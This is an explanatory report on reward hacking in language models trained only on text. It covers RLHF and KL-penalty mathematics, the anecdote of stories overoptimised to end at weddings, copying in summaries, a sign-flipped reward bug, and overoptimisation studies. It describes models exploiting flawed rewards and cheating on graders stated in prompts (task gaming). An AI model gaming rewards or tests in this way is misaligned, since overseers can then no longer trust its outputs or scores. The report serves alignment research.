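# Reward hacking in language models trained only on text: how models reach rewarded outcomes by unintended means

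## How a language model is trained to earn a reward for text

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Drawing one token after another from those probabilities produces writing. The model learns the probabilities by predicting enormous amounts of existing text, much of it from the web, so it imitates good and bad writing alike. Developers who want more than imitation usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes, a procedure gives the writing a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring writing more likely.

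The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. Reward hacking usually means earning a high reward in training through behaviour that the developers did not want to reward. The familiar examples involve software agents that play video games or tamper with files, but a model that only writes text can do it too. For example, one model that researchers tuned for positive sentiment began ending its stories at wedding parties.

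### From prompt to update

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), describes an early version of the procedure that is simple enough to follow through a single example. One of the tasks they gave a version of the language model GPT-2 was to continue excerpts from books in a "positive and happy" way. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The model has to write the next 24 tokens.

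Here x is the excerpt, or prompt, and y is the continuation. Researchers call the model a policy when they regard it as a rule that assigns a probability, π(y|x), to each possible continuation of a prompt. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training starts from the base model, ρ, so π and ρ are identical at first. The base model's continuations of the police-station scene are unremarkable. In one, a visitor introduces herself and her friend Mike.

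A training run used two million continuations, far too many for people to score, so Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model to score them. They showed human labellers an excerpt with four continuations, asked which was best, and collected about 5,000 such choices. The reward model, r, is a second network that takes a prompt x and a continuation y and returns one number. Training converts the four continuations' numbers into probabilities, giving continuation i the probability exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)), and adjusts the network until the labellers' picks get high probabilities. Reinforcement learning against a reward model of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The human judgements are noisy. On sentiment, the researchers' picks matched those of the hired labellers 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

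The last step is to update the policy. Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at once. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets out a form in which the core idea is easier to see. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts their mean reward from each one's reward. Suppose four continuations of the police-station scene score 1.2, 0.2, −0.4 and −1.0, so that the mean is zero. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the continuation that scored 1.2, slightly raises the probability of those in the one that scored 0.2, and lowers the probability of those in the other two.

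The model receives a single reward, after the final token. In this form of the update, the words that earned the score can be distinguished from the others only over many samples. In one continuation written after training, a constable turns to the visitors with a smile and wishes the ladies a good afternoon. Labellers preferred the trained policy's sentiment continuations to the base model's in 88 percent of comparisons.

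### What text-only training leaves out

The standard reinforcement learning concepts of state, action and transition apply easily to text. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. Han and Hu describe generation this way, as does *From r to Q* (2024). A coarser description treats the whole response as one action in a one-step episode. Both descriptions give the same training objective, the expected reward of the finished response. Text-only training means training of this sort, with a prompt, a written continuation and a score.

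In text-only training, a model can only write. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with agentic training, where the model also issues structured actions that call a search tool or change an environment, and the results feed into what it sees next. Such a model can cheat by rewriting the tests that score it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts test rewriting in a separate category, together with tampering with logs and other channels of observation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction between flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. A text-only model has no files to edit or tools to call, so it can affect its reward only by writing text that influences whatever reads it.

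Code is a borderline case. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a 2026 essay, mentions a program that passes every test by returning an object rigged to count as equal to anything. The model only wrote text, but a machine then ran it, so the example falls outside text-only training as this report uses the term.

Restricting the policy to text doesn't improve the reward, but it makes cases of reward hacking easier to study because a researcher can read everything the policy did.

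### The penalty for drifting from the base model

Left to maximise a sentiment score alone, a policy would end up writing incoherent text, as Ziegler and colleagues point out. They therefore trained on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the score for continuation y of prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability the current policy gives that continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability the base model gives it. The logarithm is natural, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes a continuation twice as likely as the base model does, the penalty is β log 2, or about 0.69β. If the policy makes it less likely, the penalty becomes a bonus. The average log ratio over continuations sampled from the policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and ρ, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from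 another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty.

The KL penalty preserves some variety in the output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. The tasks required both qualities, but labellers were asked to judge only style. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still give this combination of reward and KL penalty as the standard RLHF objective.

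For a given β, it is possible to write down the policy that does best under the penalised reward:

π∗(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π∗ is the optimal policy, exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all continuations, Z(x), turns it into probabilities. One line of algebra shows that, for any policy π, the average penalised reward on prompt x equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π∗). The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the average penalised reward is highest when π equals π∗.

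The optimal policy reweights the base model by multiplying each continuation's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward divided by β. A rare continuation can become common if its reward is high enough relative to β. Suppose one base-model continuation in a million is odd in some way and scores 1.5, while everything else scores 0. With β at 1, the odd kind rises to between four and five in a million, which is still too rare to notice. With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of news articles, the factor is exp(15), about 3.3 million, and the odd kind makes up roughly 77 percent of what the optimal policy writes. A score of 1.5 is plausible, because they scaled their reward model to have variance 1 on the base model's text, so 1.5 is one and a half standard deviations above the average.

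The formula accounts for quality only through r. If the reward model overrates an odd kind of text, the exponential amplifies that error just as it would amplify a deserved high score. Ziegler and colleagues found that policies allowed to drift further from the base model earned more reward but wrote less natural text. Past some point, a higher score no longer means better text, which is called overoptimisation.

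The formula describes the result of ideal training, which real training may not reach. A policy can learn only from continuations it has generated, and it may not generate a one-in-a-million continuation for a long time. In the sentiment experiment, a significant gap remained between the trained policies and the estimated optimum after two million continuations, though longer training largely closed it. Presumably, a policy usually reaches a rare, high-scoring continuation through similar, more common ones that score fairly well. It can never reach a continuation to which the base model gives zero probability, since multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero.

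### Ends, means and misgeneralisation

A model can earn a high reward and still fail in several ways. One is that the reward favours the wrong goal. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on human choices and another on the score of a classifier that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. Labellers looking for happy continuations preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77 percent of contexts. The qualities that make a product review positive evidently differ somewhat from those that make a scene in a book happy.

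In other cases, a model achieves the intended result by unintended means. For their summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. The policy learned to copy, which is an easy way to be accurate. On news articles, it copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 of its summaries accurate, compared with 19 of 30 for a model that had learned from human-written summaries.

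But the labellers also preferred the copied news summaries to the human-written references 84 percent of the time, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying because that check is quick. If so, the reward favoured the wrong goal after all. The summaries fit both explanations, so we can't tell which is right without knowing how the labellers judged them.

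A policy can also come to pursue a means as though it were an end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes where keys open chests and only opened chests earn reward. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a similar failure in a language model. They gave Gopher ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknowns whose values it had to ask the user for. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The model was following examples in a prompt, with no reward involved, but it had still turned a question that was useful for finding an answer into a fixed step.

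The reward itself can also be wrong. People often choose something for what they expect it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a reward model fitted to such choices can reward the means themselves. A policy can then score well by continuing to pursue the means instead of the outcome people wanted.

Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour of their maze agent goal misgeneralisation. They define this as a trained agent earning low reward in a changed environment because, though still capable, it appears to optimise a different reward. Shah and colleagues extend the idea to any learning system. They require that the training feedback was correct and that the system could still carry out the intended goal in the new situation, so a model that merely breaks down does not qualify.

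People disagree about whether "misgeneralisation" also fits a model that does well on its training reward. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI that learns to make people happy with jokes and flowers and later locks everyone in cells and pumps them full of opiates. A researcher who worked on the Langosco paper replied that this is not goal misgeneralisation. If the reward was for happiness, and drugged prisoners count as happy, the AI is doing well on its training objective and the fault lies in the specification.

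Other replies defended a looser use, in which "mis-" means only that the software did something its programmers did not intend, as when a program misbehaves. One commenter disagreed, saying the word suggests that there is a natural, correct way to generalise and that the system has strayed from it. The post also objects that a primate that invents condoms has not misapplied its concept of genetic fitness, because it never had one.

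The strict definition is more useful for diagnosis because a researcher can apply it by checking whether the odd behaviour still scores well. In RLHF, however, "the training objective" could mean either the reward model's score or the human judgement that the score was supposed to predict. A story that the reward model overrates does well on the score but badly by human judgement, and in that case the reward model is the part of the system that generalised badly.

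Here, "means-ends misgeneralisation", which is not a settled term, refers to cases where a policy reaches a rewarded end by unintended means or comes to pursue a means for its own sake, whether or not its reward stays high. "Goal misgeneralisation" has its usual, narrower meaning, where a policy's behaviour looked right in training but the policy competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

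### Two phenomena called reward hacking

The term "reward hacking" is used just as loosely. *AI Finds A Way* treats it as another name for specification gaming, and Wang and colleagues even list goal misgeneralisation among its synonyms and closely related terms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining the mechanisms the term covers into a single rate.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes a clearer division between misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that scores highly under the reward function, though the developers don't want it to. Diagnosing this requires the model, the reward it trained on and some idea of the reward the developers wanted, not just the behaviour. In task gaming, the model cheats on a task or criterion stated in the prompt. Whether it has cheated depends on what the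 user intended, and it need not have trained against that criterion.

Exploiting a faulty reward and gaming a stated task can each occur without the other. A reward model that slightly overvalues the word "genuinely" will produce a policy that overuses it without cheating on any stated task. A model asked for a haiku that will be judged partly on its number of nature words may game the task by repeating "tree" and "leaf". It could have learned to do this without a faulty reward, since training on documents about reward hacking is enough to induce task gaming.

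The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because fixing the reward will not remove a habit that the reward did not cause. The essay recommends keeping "reward hacking" for exploitation of a misspecified training reward and calling the other behavior "task gaming". This report uses the terms that way from here on.

The division becomes less clear for a hypothetical model that works out how it is scored in training and cares about the score for its own sake. For such a model, earning reward would itself be a task to cheat at. The essay argues that nobody has yet observed one, and that the vocabulary should not assume it exists. A commenter who takes the possibility more seriously replied that for a model fully aware of its situation, reward hacking would always be task gaming.

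In current models, reinforcement learning is at least one cause of cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested finished models in eight settings where they could cheat. One was a text-only multiple-choice question, with a note in the prompt that the grader would give the most points to a particular wrong answer. The paper compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair the later model cheated more, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

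That is good evidence that reward training can increase task gaming, but weaker evidence about how it does so. The training may have rewarded similar cheats, since many of its exercises were in code, or the models may have learned honest problem-solving that carried over into cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave both explanations open. A finished model's rate of cheating does not by itself show that its training reward was at fault.

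## Stories that always ended at a wedding party

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the Ziegler paper, once told another researcher about a GPT model whose stories all eventually ended at a wedding party, whatever the opening. While he was at OpenAI, his team had rewarded the model for positive sentiment and accidentally overoptimised it. The other researcher, who writes under the name janus, published the anecdote in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a LessWrong post about models with oddly uniform output.

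Most of the ways the model brought a story to a wedding party made sense in the plot. In at least one sample, though, it wrote a section break, dropped the story it had been given and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

Little is documented about this case. janus heard about it from Christiano in conversation and introduced the retelling with "something like this". Nobody has published the samples, the reward model or the value of β. The team tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, so we don't know how the policy would have handled nonfiction prompts. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into the behaviour further. Nobody has described how the team noticed it, though reading a few samples would have been enough. When *AI Finds A Way* retold the anecdote in 2026, its only sources were janus's post and Christiano's comment under it.

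### The nearest published experiment

Ziegler and colleagues ran a "mock sentiment task" whose details are public. It used the same kind of reward and text as the wedding policy, though nobody has said that the policy came out of that project.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted a reward they knew exactly, so they could check how well training optimised it. They used the log odds from their Amazon review classifier. If the classifier gives text a probability p of being positive, the reward is log(p/(1 − p)). A p of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, a p of 0.99 gives about 4.6, and a p of 0.9997 gives about 8.1. As in the police-station example, the policy added 24 tokens to a 32- to 64-token excerpt from BookCorpus, a large collection of books. The classifier then scored the excerpt and the continuation together.

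Some runs trained directly on the classifier's score. In others, a simulated labeller always picked the continuation that the classifier scored higher, and a reward model learned from those picks. Between 20,000 and 60,000 picks were enough for these runs to do nearly as well as the ones trained directly on the score.

Because the researchers knew the reward, they could also estimate the optimal policy, which is the base model reweighted by exp(r/β). They sampled many continuations from the base model and gave each one that weight. This method works only fairly close to the base model. Further out, the optimal policy consists mostly of continuations too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. The trained policies' rewards kept rising in that region, but the researchers had no estimate of the optimum to compare them with.

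When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the policy continued three unrelated excerpts with the same gibberish, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this 99.97 percent likely to be positive. An extra reward for varied output only produced different gibberish. The wedding policy still wrote readable stories, so something must have kept it near the base model, presumably a KL penalty too weak to prevent the weddings or a training run that stopped before the stories became gibberish.

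With the penalty in place, the mock policy also wrote readable prose, and none of its published samples mentions a wedding. It did tend to slip into the language of reviews, a milder habit. In one sample, a tense scene between two characters called Gunnar and Ailia continues with somebody declaring, "I love this whole room." The policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained on human choices tended to write about smiles instead. Somebody smiles, or has a great smile, in seven of its nine published sentiment samples, compared with two of the mock policy's nine and none of the base model's. Nine samples are very few, but a smile, like a wedding, is an easy and reliable sign of happiness.

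### How a rare ending takes over

The reweighting that makes rare, high-scoring text common also determines which kind of wedding a policy ends up writing. Suppose, with invented frequencies and rewards, that the base model continues stories in only three ways. It writes an ordinary continuation 99 percent of the time, turns smoothly to a wedding slightly less than 1 percent of the time, and writes a section break followed by a wedding once in 10,000 times. The section break followed by a wedding scores highest because a fresh start leaves more room for the wedding. The three right-hand columns show the share of each continuation under the optimal policy.

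| Continuation | Base probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 1 | 64% | 3% | 0% |
| Smooth turn to a wedding | 0.0099 | 5 | 35% | 90% | 40% |
| Section break, then a wedding | 0.0001 | 6 | 1% | 7% | 60% |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.99 × e¹ ≈ 2.69, 0.0099 × e⁵ ≈ 1.47 and 0.0001 × e⁶ ≈ 0.04. Dividing each weight by their sum gives its share.

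A rarer continuation becomes more likely than a more common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between their base probabilities. The smooth turn is 100 times rarer than an ordinary continuation and scores 4 points more, so it overtakes the ordinary continuation when β falls below 4/log 100, or about 0.87. The section break is 99 times rarer than the smooth turn and scores 1 point more, so it overtakes the smooth turn only when β falls below 1/log 99, or about 0.22. If the two kinds of wedding earned the same reward, the smooth turn would stay 99 times as common as the section break at every value of β.

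None of this requires much drift from the base model. At β = 0.2, the policy in the example has a KL divergence from the base model of about 6.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats for the sentiment policy they trained on human choices. Making an event of base probability p nearly certain, while leaving the rest of the text unchanged, adds −log p to the divergence. Ten nats is therefore enough to make a policy almost always write an ending that the base model writes once in 22,000 continuations. The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves in total, but all of that movement can be on one subject.

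If all weddings scored the same, the optimal policy would at least keep the base model's full variety of them, but a real network may not. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers policies that can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. When β is small, any gain in the chance of producing a rewarded output outweighs a loss of resemblance to the base model, and the networks most likely to produce a rewarded output tend to produce only a few different outputs. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction. The wedding policy doesn't seem to have narrowed that much, since its stories took different routes to the party.

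### Why weddings

In a comment quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, Christiano says the reward came from a weak sentiment predictor that was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then score highest however the story began.

If the reward was a log odds, as in the mock task, this explanation needs very little else, because the reward then measures the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier is 99 percent sure that a picnic scene is positive and 99.9 percent sure about a wedding. A reader may find the two equally happy, but the reward is 4.6 for the picnic and 6.9 for the wedding. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the wedding's probability by about 100 relative to the picnic's. The policy can therefore favor weddings even if they aren't the happiest scenes in fiction, as long as they are the least ambiguous.

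*AI Finds A Way* suggests another "likely" cause, that human labellers consistently ranked stories about weddings as highly positive. It gives no evidence for this, and it assumes that labellers were involved. janus called the reward a positive sentiment reward model and Christiano called it a weak predictor, but both descriptions would fit a classifier of product reviews as well as a model of human choices.

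If there were labellers, however, a mild preference for weddings would have been enough. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that preference training with a KL penalty greatly over-represents majority preferences. Suppose 60 percent of labellers find a wedding happier than a birthday. A reward model that fits their choices scores the wedding higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the base model writes both equally often and the KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the optimal policy writes the wedding 98 percent of the time.

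Ziegler and colleagues also accidentally trained a model to write about a single subject. A bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so a policy trained on human judgements optimised for negative sentiment while still writing natural language. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The written instructions make the cause clear in this case, but nobody has produced a comparable rule about weddings.

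Both explanations rely on the same amplification and differ only in where they say the gap in reward came from. Anyone with the original reward model could easily tell them apart by scoring a few hundred happy scenes, asking people to compare the same scenes, and checking whether people's choices favoured weddings as the scores did. Christiano's explanation seems more likely, since he was there and it doesn't assume anything unusual about the labellers, but it too is a guess made after the fact.

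The training algorithm may also contribute. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn (2023) imagine a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The algorithm compares each reward with a running estimate of the reward. The reward for "wedding" is above the estimate, so the word becomes more likely. The reward for "party" then lowers the estimate, so the next "wedding" exceeds it and becomes more likely again. In their worked sequence, the probability of "wedding" rises from 50 to 88 percent in four tries and would keep rising towards 100 percent, even though the difference in reward never changes.

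Commenters blamed the fixed learning rate or too little exploration, and according to a footnote to the post, a decaying learning rate probably stops the runaway. Without a KL penalty, however, writing "wedding" every time is the best policy, so an algorithm that converges on it is working correctly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the aim of maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as merely opposing that aim. The update equation might explain how quickly a policy settles on weddings, but it can't explain why weddings scored higher.

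### The section break

janus was most interested in the sample with the section break. Earlier text constrains what can plausibly come next, and a break removes much of that constraint. The post therefore suggests that the break may be an example of instrumentally convergent power-seeking. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, and "power" here has a technical sense, due to the researcher Alex Turner and colleagues, of moving towards larger sets of possible end states. A model that writes a break has more endings open to it than a model stuck in the middle of a funeral.

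The optimal policy's probability for the next token is the base model's probability for it, multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible continuations from there, and then normalised. The policy would therefore make a section break more likely than the base model does if high-scoring endings are easier to reach after it.

But in that calculation, a section break helps only by giving access to one high-scoring ending, and the number of dull endings it opens up makes no difference. A single sample is also weak evidence that training favoured breaks at all. Novels contain section breaks, so a base model trained on fiction already writes them, and a policy that ends every story at a wedding will sometimes put the wedding after one.

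janus made three predictions:

- The policy will break off the story more often when no short, plausible transition to a wedding is available, for instance after an opening unlike those in training.
- It will do so more often with further optimisation.
- Other overoptimised models will behave similarly.

The first two predictions also follow from the reweighting formula, without any general tendency to widen options. In the invented example at β = 0.5, if the story opens in a submarine under attack, where a smooth turn to a wedding is as rare as a section break followed by one, the share of section breaks rises from 7 percent to 63 percent. More optimisation (a smaller β) also raises the share if the fresh start scores higher. Confirming these predictions would therefore be weak evidence about power-seeking. A better test would open the story in the middle of a wedding. A policy that uses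 section breaks to reach weddings would gain nothing by writing one there, but a policy that had learned a general habit of escaping its prompt might still do so.

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of the three. The closest evidence on the third is about how uniform a model's outputs become. *SuperHF* (2023), which proposes an alternative to RLHF, measured how similar pairs of completions were for prompts from the same dataset. Without a KL penalty, the model earned its highest rewards and wrote very similar completions. With a substantial penalty, it kept almost all of its variety and its reward was only slightly lower. OpenAI's overoptimised summaries, which all followed one template, fit the same pattern. Neither case involved section breaks or a model abandoning one text to start a better one.

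### Mode collapse and a mistaken culprit

The wedding story is a secondary example in janus's post, which is mainly about mode collapse, a term janus uses to mean a drastic bias towards particular completions and patterns. The main example is text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", it gave almost the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often assigned more than 99 percent probability to the next token. When janus rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue, it frequently returned to the same closing sentence. janus called such endings attractors.

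text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different kinds of prompt, but every story the OpenAI team tried led to the same attractor, a wedding party. This may be because text-davinci-002 learned to answer requests, where the best reply depends on the request, while the OpenAI team's model learned to raise a sentiment score, which favours the same content after any opening. janus suggested instead that a model might first acquire many attractors, which then merge into one as optimisation continues.

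That suggestion assumed that both models had gone through the same sort of training, which they had not. janus later added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The post's title had originally ended with "due to RLHF", and for months nobody in a position to know had contradicted janus. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, which is a form of imitation. It also repeated one of janus's tests, a request for a random whole number between 0 and 100. text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, but its successor text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, showed no such bias.

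The retest covered only a handful of prompts, and it measured the spread of probability over the next token. One commenter pointed out that this measure could miss the wedding policy, because a model can have many likely options for each token and still end every story at a wedding party.

Later measurements support the commenter's claim. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared successive versions of Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, by drawing 16 outputs for each prompt. On creative writing, the base model's 16 stories were equivalent to about 6.9 stories with distinct meanings, while the fully trained models' stories were equivalent to about 2.6. However, in the version trained to reason before answering, variety of wording rose sharply over the same stages. A judge model also preferred the trained models' stories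 to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, so some of the lost variety may have been unwanted.

Most of the reasoning version's loss of diversity came from fine-tuning on the outputs of two other models, which removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93 percent. Reinforcement learning could still have caused the wedding endings, because those versions had no reward for creative writing, and a reward that ignores the content of stories is unlikely to narrow it. But these results do mean that uniform output alone is poor evidence of reward hacking.

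Karouzos and colleagues compared outputs written for the same prompt. Even by that measure, a policy like Christiano's might have looked fairly varied if its stories differed enough before they reached the wedding party. Comparing stories with unrelated openings is more revealing.

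## Summaries tuned too hard against a learned reward

Nobody kept good records of the wedding policy, but between 2019 and 2022 OpenAI published detailed accounts of other policies that exploited learned rewards. Most of these policies were trained to write summaries. The models are very small by 2026 standards, and later work has confirmed some of the conclusions and changed others.

### Why GPT-2 copied

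Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, to which people often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The main policies, trained on 60,000 comparisons, copied nearly every sentence of their news summaries straight from the article, and 71 percent of the sentences in their Reddit summaries from the post.

Copying was rewarded partly because the labellers' instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. The base model already copied about 8 percent of the sentences in its news summaries from the article, according to OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Copied sentences are usually true, whereas only 6 of 30 of the base model's summaries were accurate, so a preference for accuracy would have reinforced copying. After training, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model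 trained to imitate human-written summaries.

The policy copied selectively. It reused the first three words of 28 percent of Reddit posts, and only 0.2 percent of those that opened with filler such as "hi" or "so". But the base model also skipped such openings, so the reward may have encouraged copying in general rather than selective copying.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain why labellers preferred copying. They chose the copied Reddit summaries over the human-written ones in 96 percent of comparisons. They also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained policy's summary 55 percent of the time on Reddit and 60 percent on news. The researchers disagreed with these judgments, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's post suggests that labellers in a hurry followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

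An appendix to the paper weakly supports this. When choosing the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61 percent of the time, two labellers agreed 46 percent of the time, and a researcher and a labeller agreed 38 percent of the time. The labellers apparently shared a standard that the researchers didn't. But the margins of error are wide, and the main text puts agreement between researchers and labellers at 46 percent, not 38.

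A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77 percent of two-way comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

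On news, these more careful labellers still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers checked 20 cases where the opening sentences had won by a wide margin, and mostly agreed with the labellers. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The news sites had written these summaries as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. On Reddit posts, simple extracts now scored poorly.

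The 2019 labellers may therefore have been largely right to reward copying in summaries of news, but wrong to do so for Reddit posts. The comparison is imperfect because Stiennon and colleagues also filtered the Reddit posts for quality, but it suggests that the shortcut explains only some of the copying that labellers rewarded.

The copying also went away. The larger 2020 policy's summaries overlapped with the original posts slightly less than those of the model it started from. Better labels may not be the only reason, because that starting model had already learned from human-written summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a similar model, their policy copied only 6 percent of its Reddit sentences, even with the 2019 labellers.

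### A reward with its sign reversed

While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced the bug, mentioned earlier, that left a policy writing only sexually explicit text. They note that reversing the reward would normally produce incoherent text. The likely reason is that the reward used in training includes the KL penalty, so reversing all of it pays the policy to move away from natural language. The bug reversed the penalty's own sign as well, which cancelled the first reversal and left

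R(x, y) = −r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The best policy under this reward is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y)/β), which favours fluent text that labellers would like least. The reward model could have been perfectly accurate here, unlike in the copying case, where it had learned a questionable standard. Greater accuracy would only have made the output worse. The researchers suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

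### Pressing harder on one reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy before the reward model's scores became useless. They trained policies with a range of KL penalties against an early version of their reward model for Reddit summaries. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference fell behind what the reward model predicted, then declined, and eventually became negatively correlated with the prediction. The policy whose samples appear in the paper had drifted to a KL divergence of 250, compared with the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment policy.

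The policy's summaries follow a template. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It then listed the harm done, complained crudely about the landlord's behaviour and begged for help. All eight published samples contain the same insult, misspell "thought" in the same way and plead with the reader. Six mention a compromise the writer has tried, but none of the matching human-written summaries do. A reader can still work out roughly what each post was about.

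Other tests in the paper may help explain why this scored well. The researchers took good summaries of posts from a Reddit community for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher only 34 percent of the time, while their 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 75 percent of the time. Presumably many Reddit posts in the training data ask for advice, so a request for advice usually signals a complete summary. Both reward models also undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. The policy that produced the template was trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, but possibly not the version tested here, so the link is plausible but unproven.

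A more recent case looks similar. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised persistently until training collapsed.

Stiennon and colleagues say that heavy optimisation "overfits", but Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF how the problem differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy can also earn high scores from the reward model on new prompts, because its ability to raise those scores carries over. Testing on held-out prompts with the same reward model therefore won't reveal the problem, so researchers need a different measure of quality.

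### A gold model in place of people

Collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. The model had 6 billion parameters and was built for OpenAI's instruction-following models, and they treated its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday instructions, always marking the response it scored higher as the better one.

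The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised only against the small models' scores, called proxy scores, and checked the results against the large model's score, called the gold score. A gold score is a more trusted measure of quality that is kept out of training.

They optimised against the proxy reward using either reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs, or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, and a larger n means more optimisation.

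To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy, they used

d = √KL(π, π₀)

where π is the optimised policy and π₀ is the starting policy. For best-of-n, simple algebra gives the divergence. Let u be a response's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Choosing the best of n makes a response of rank u about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average logarithm of that factor, over the responses chosen, is

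KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues found that two curves fit the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

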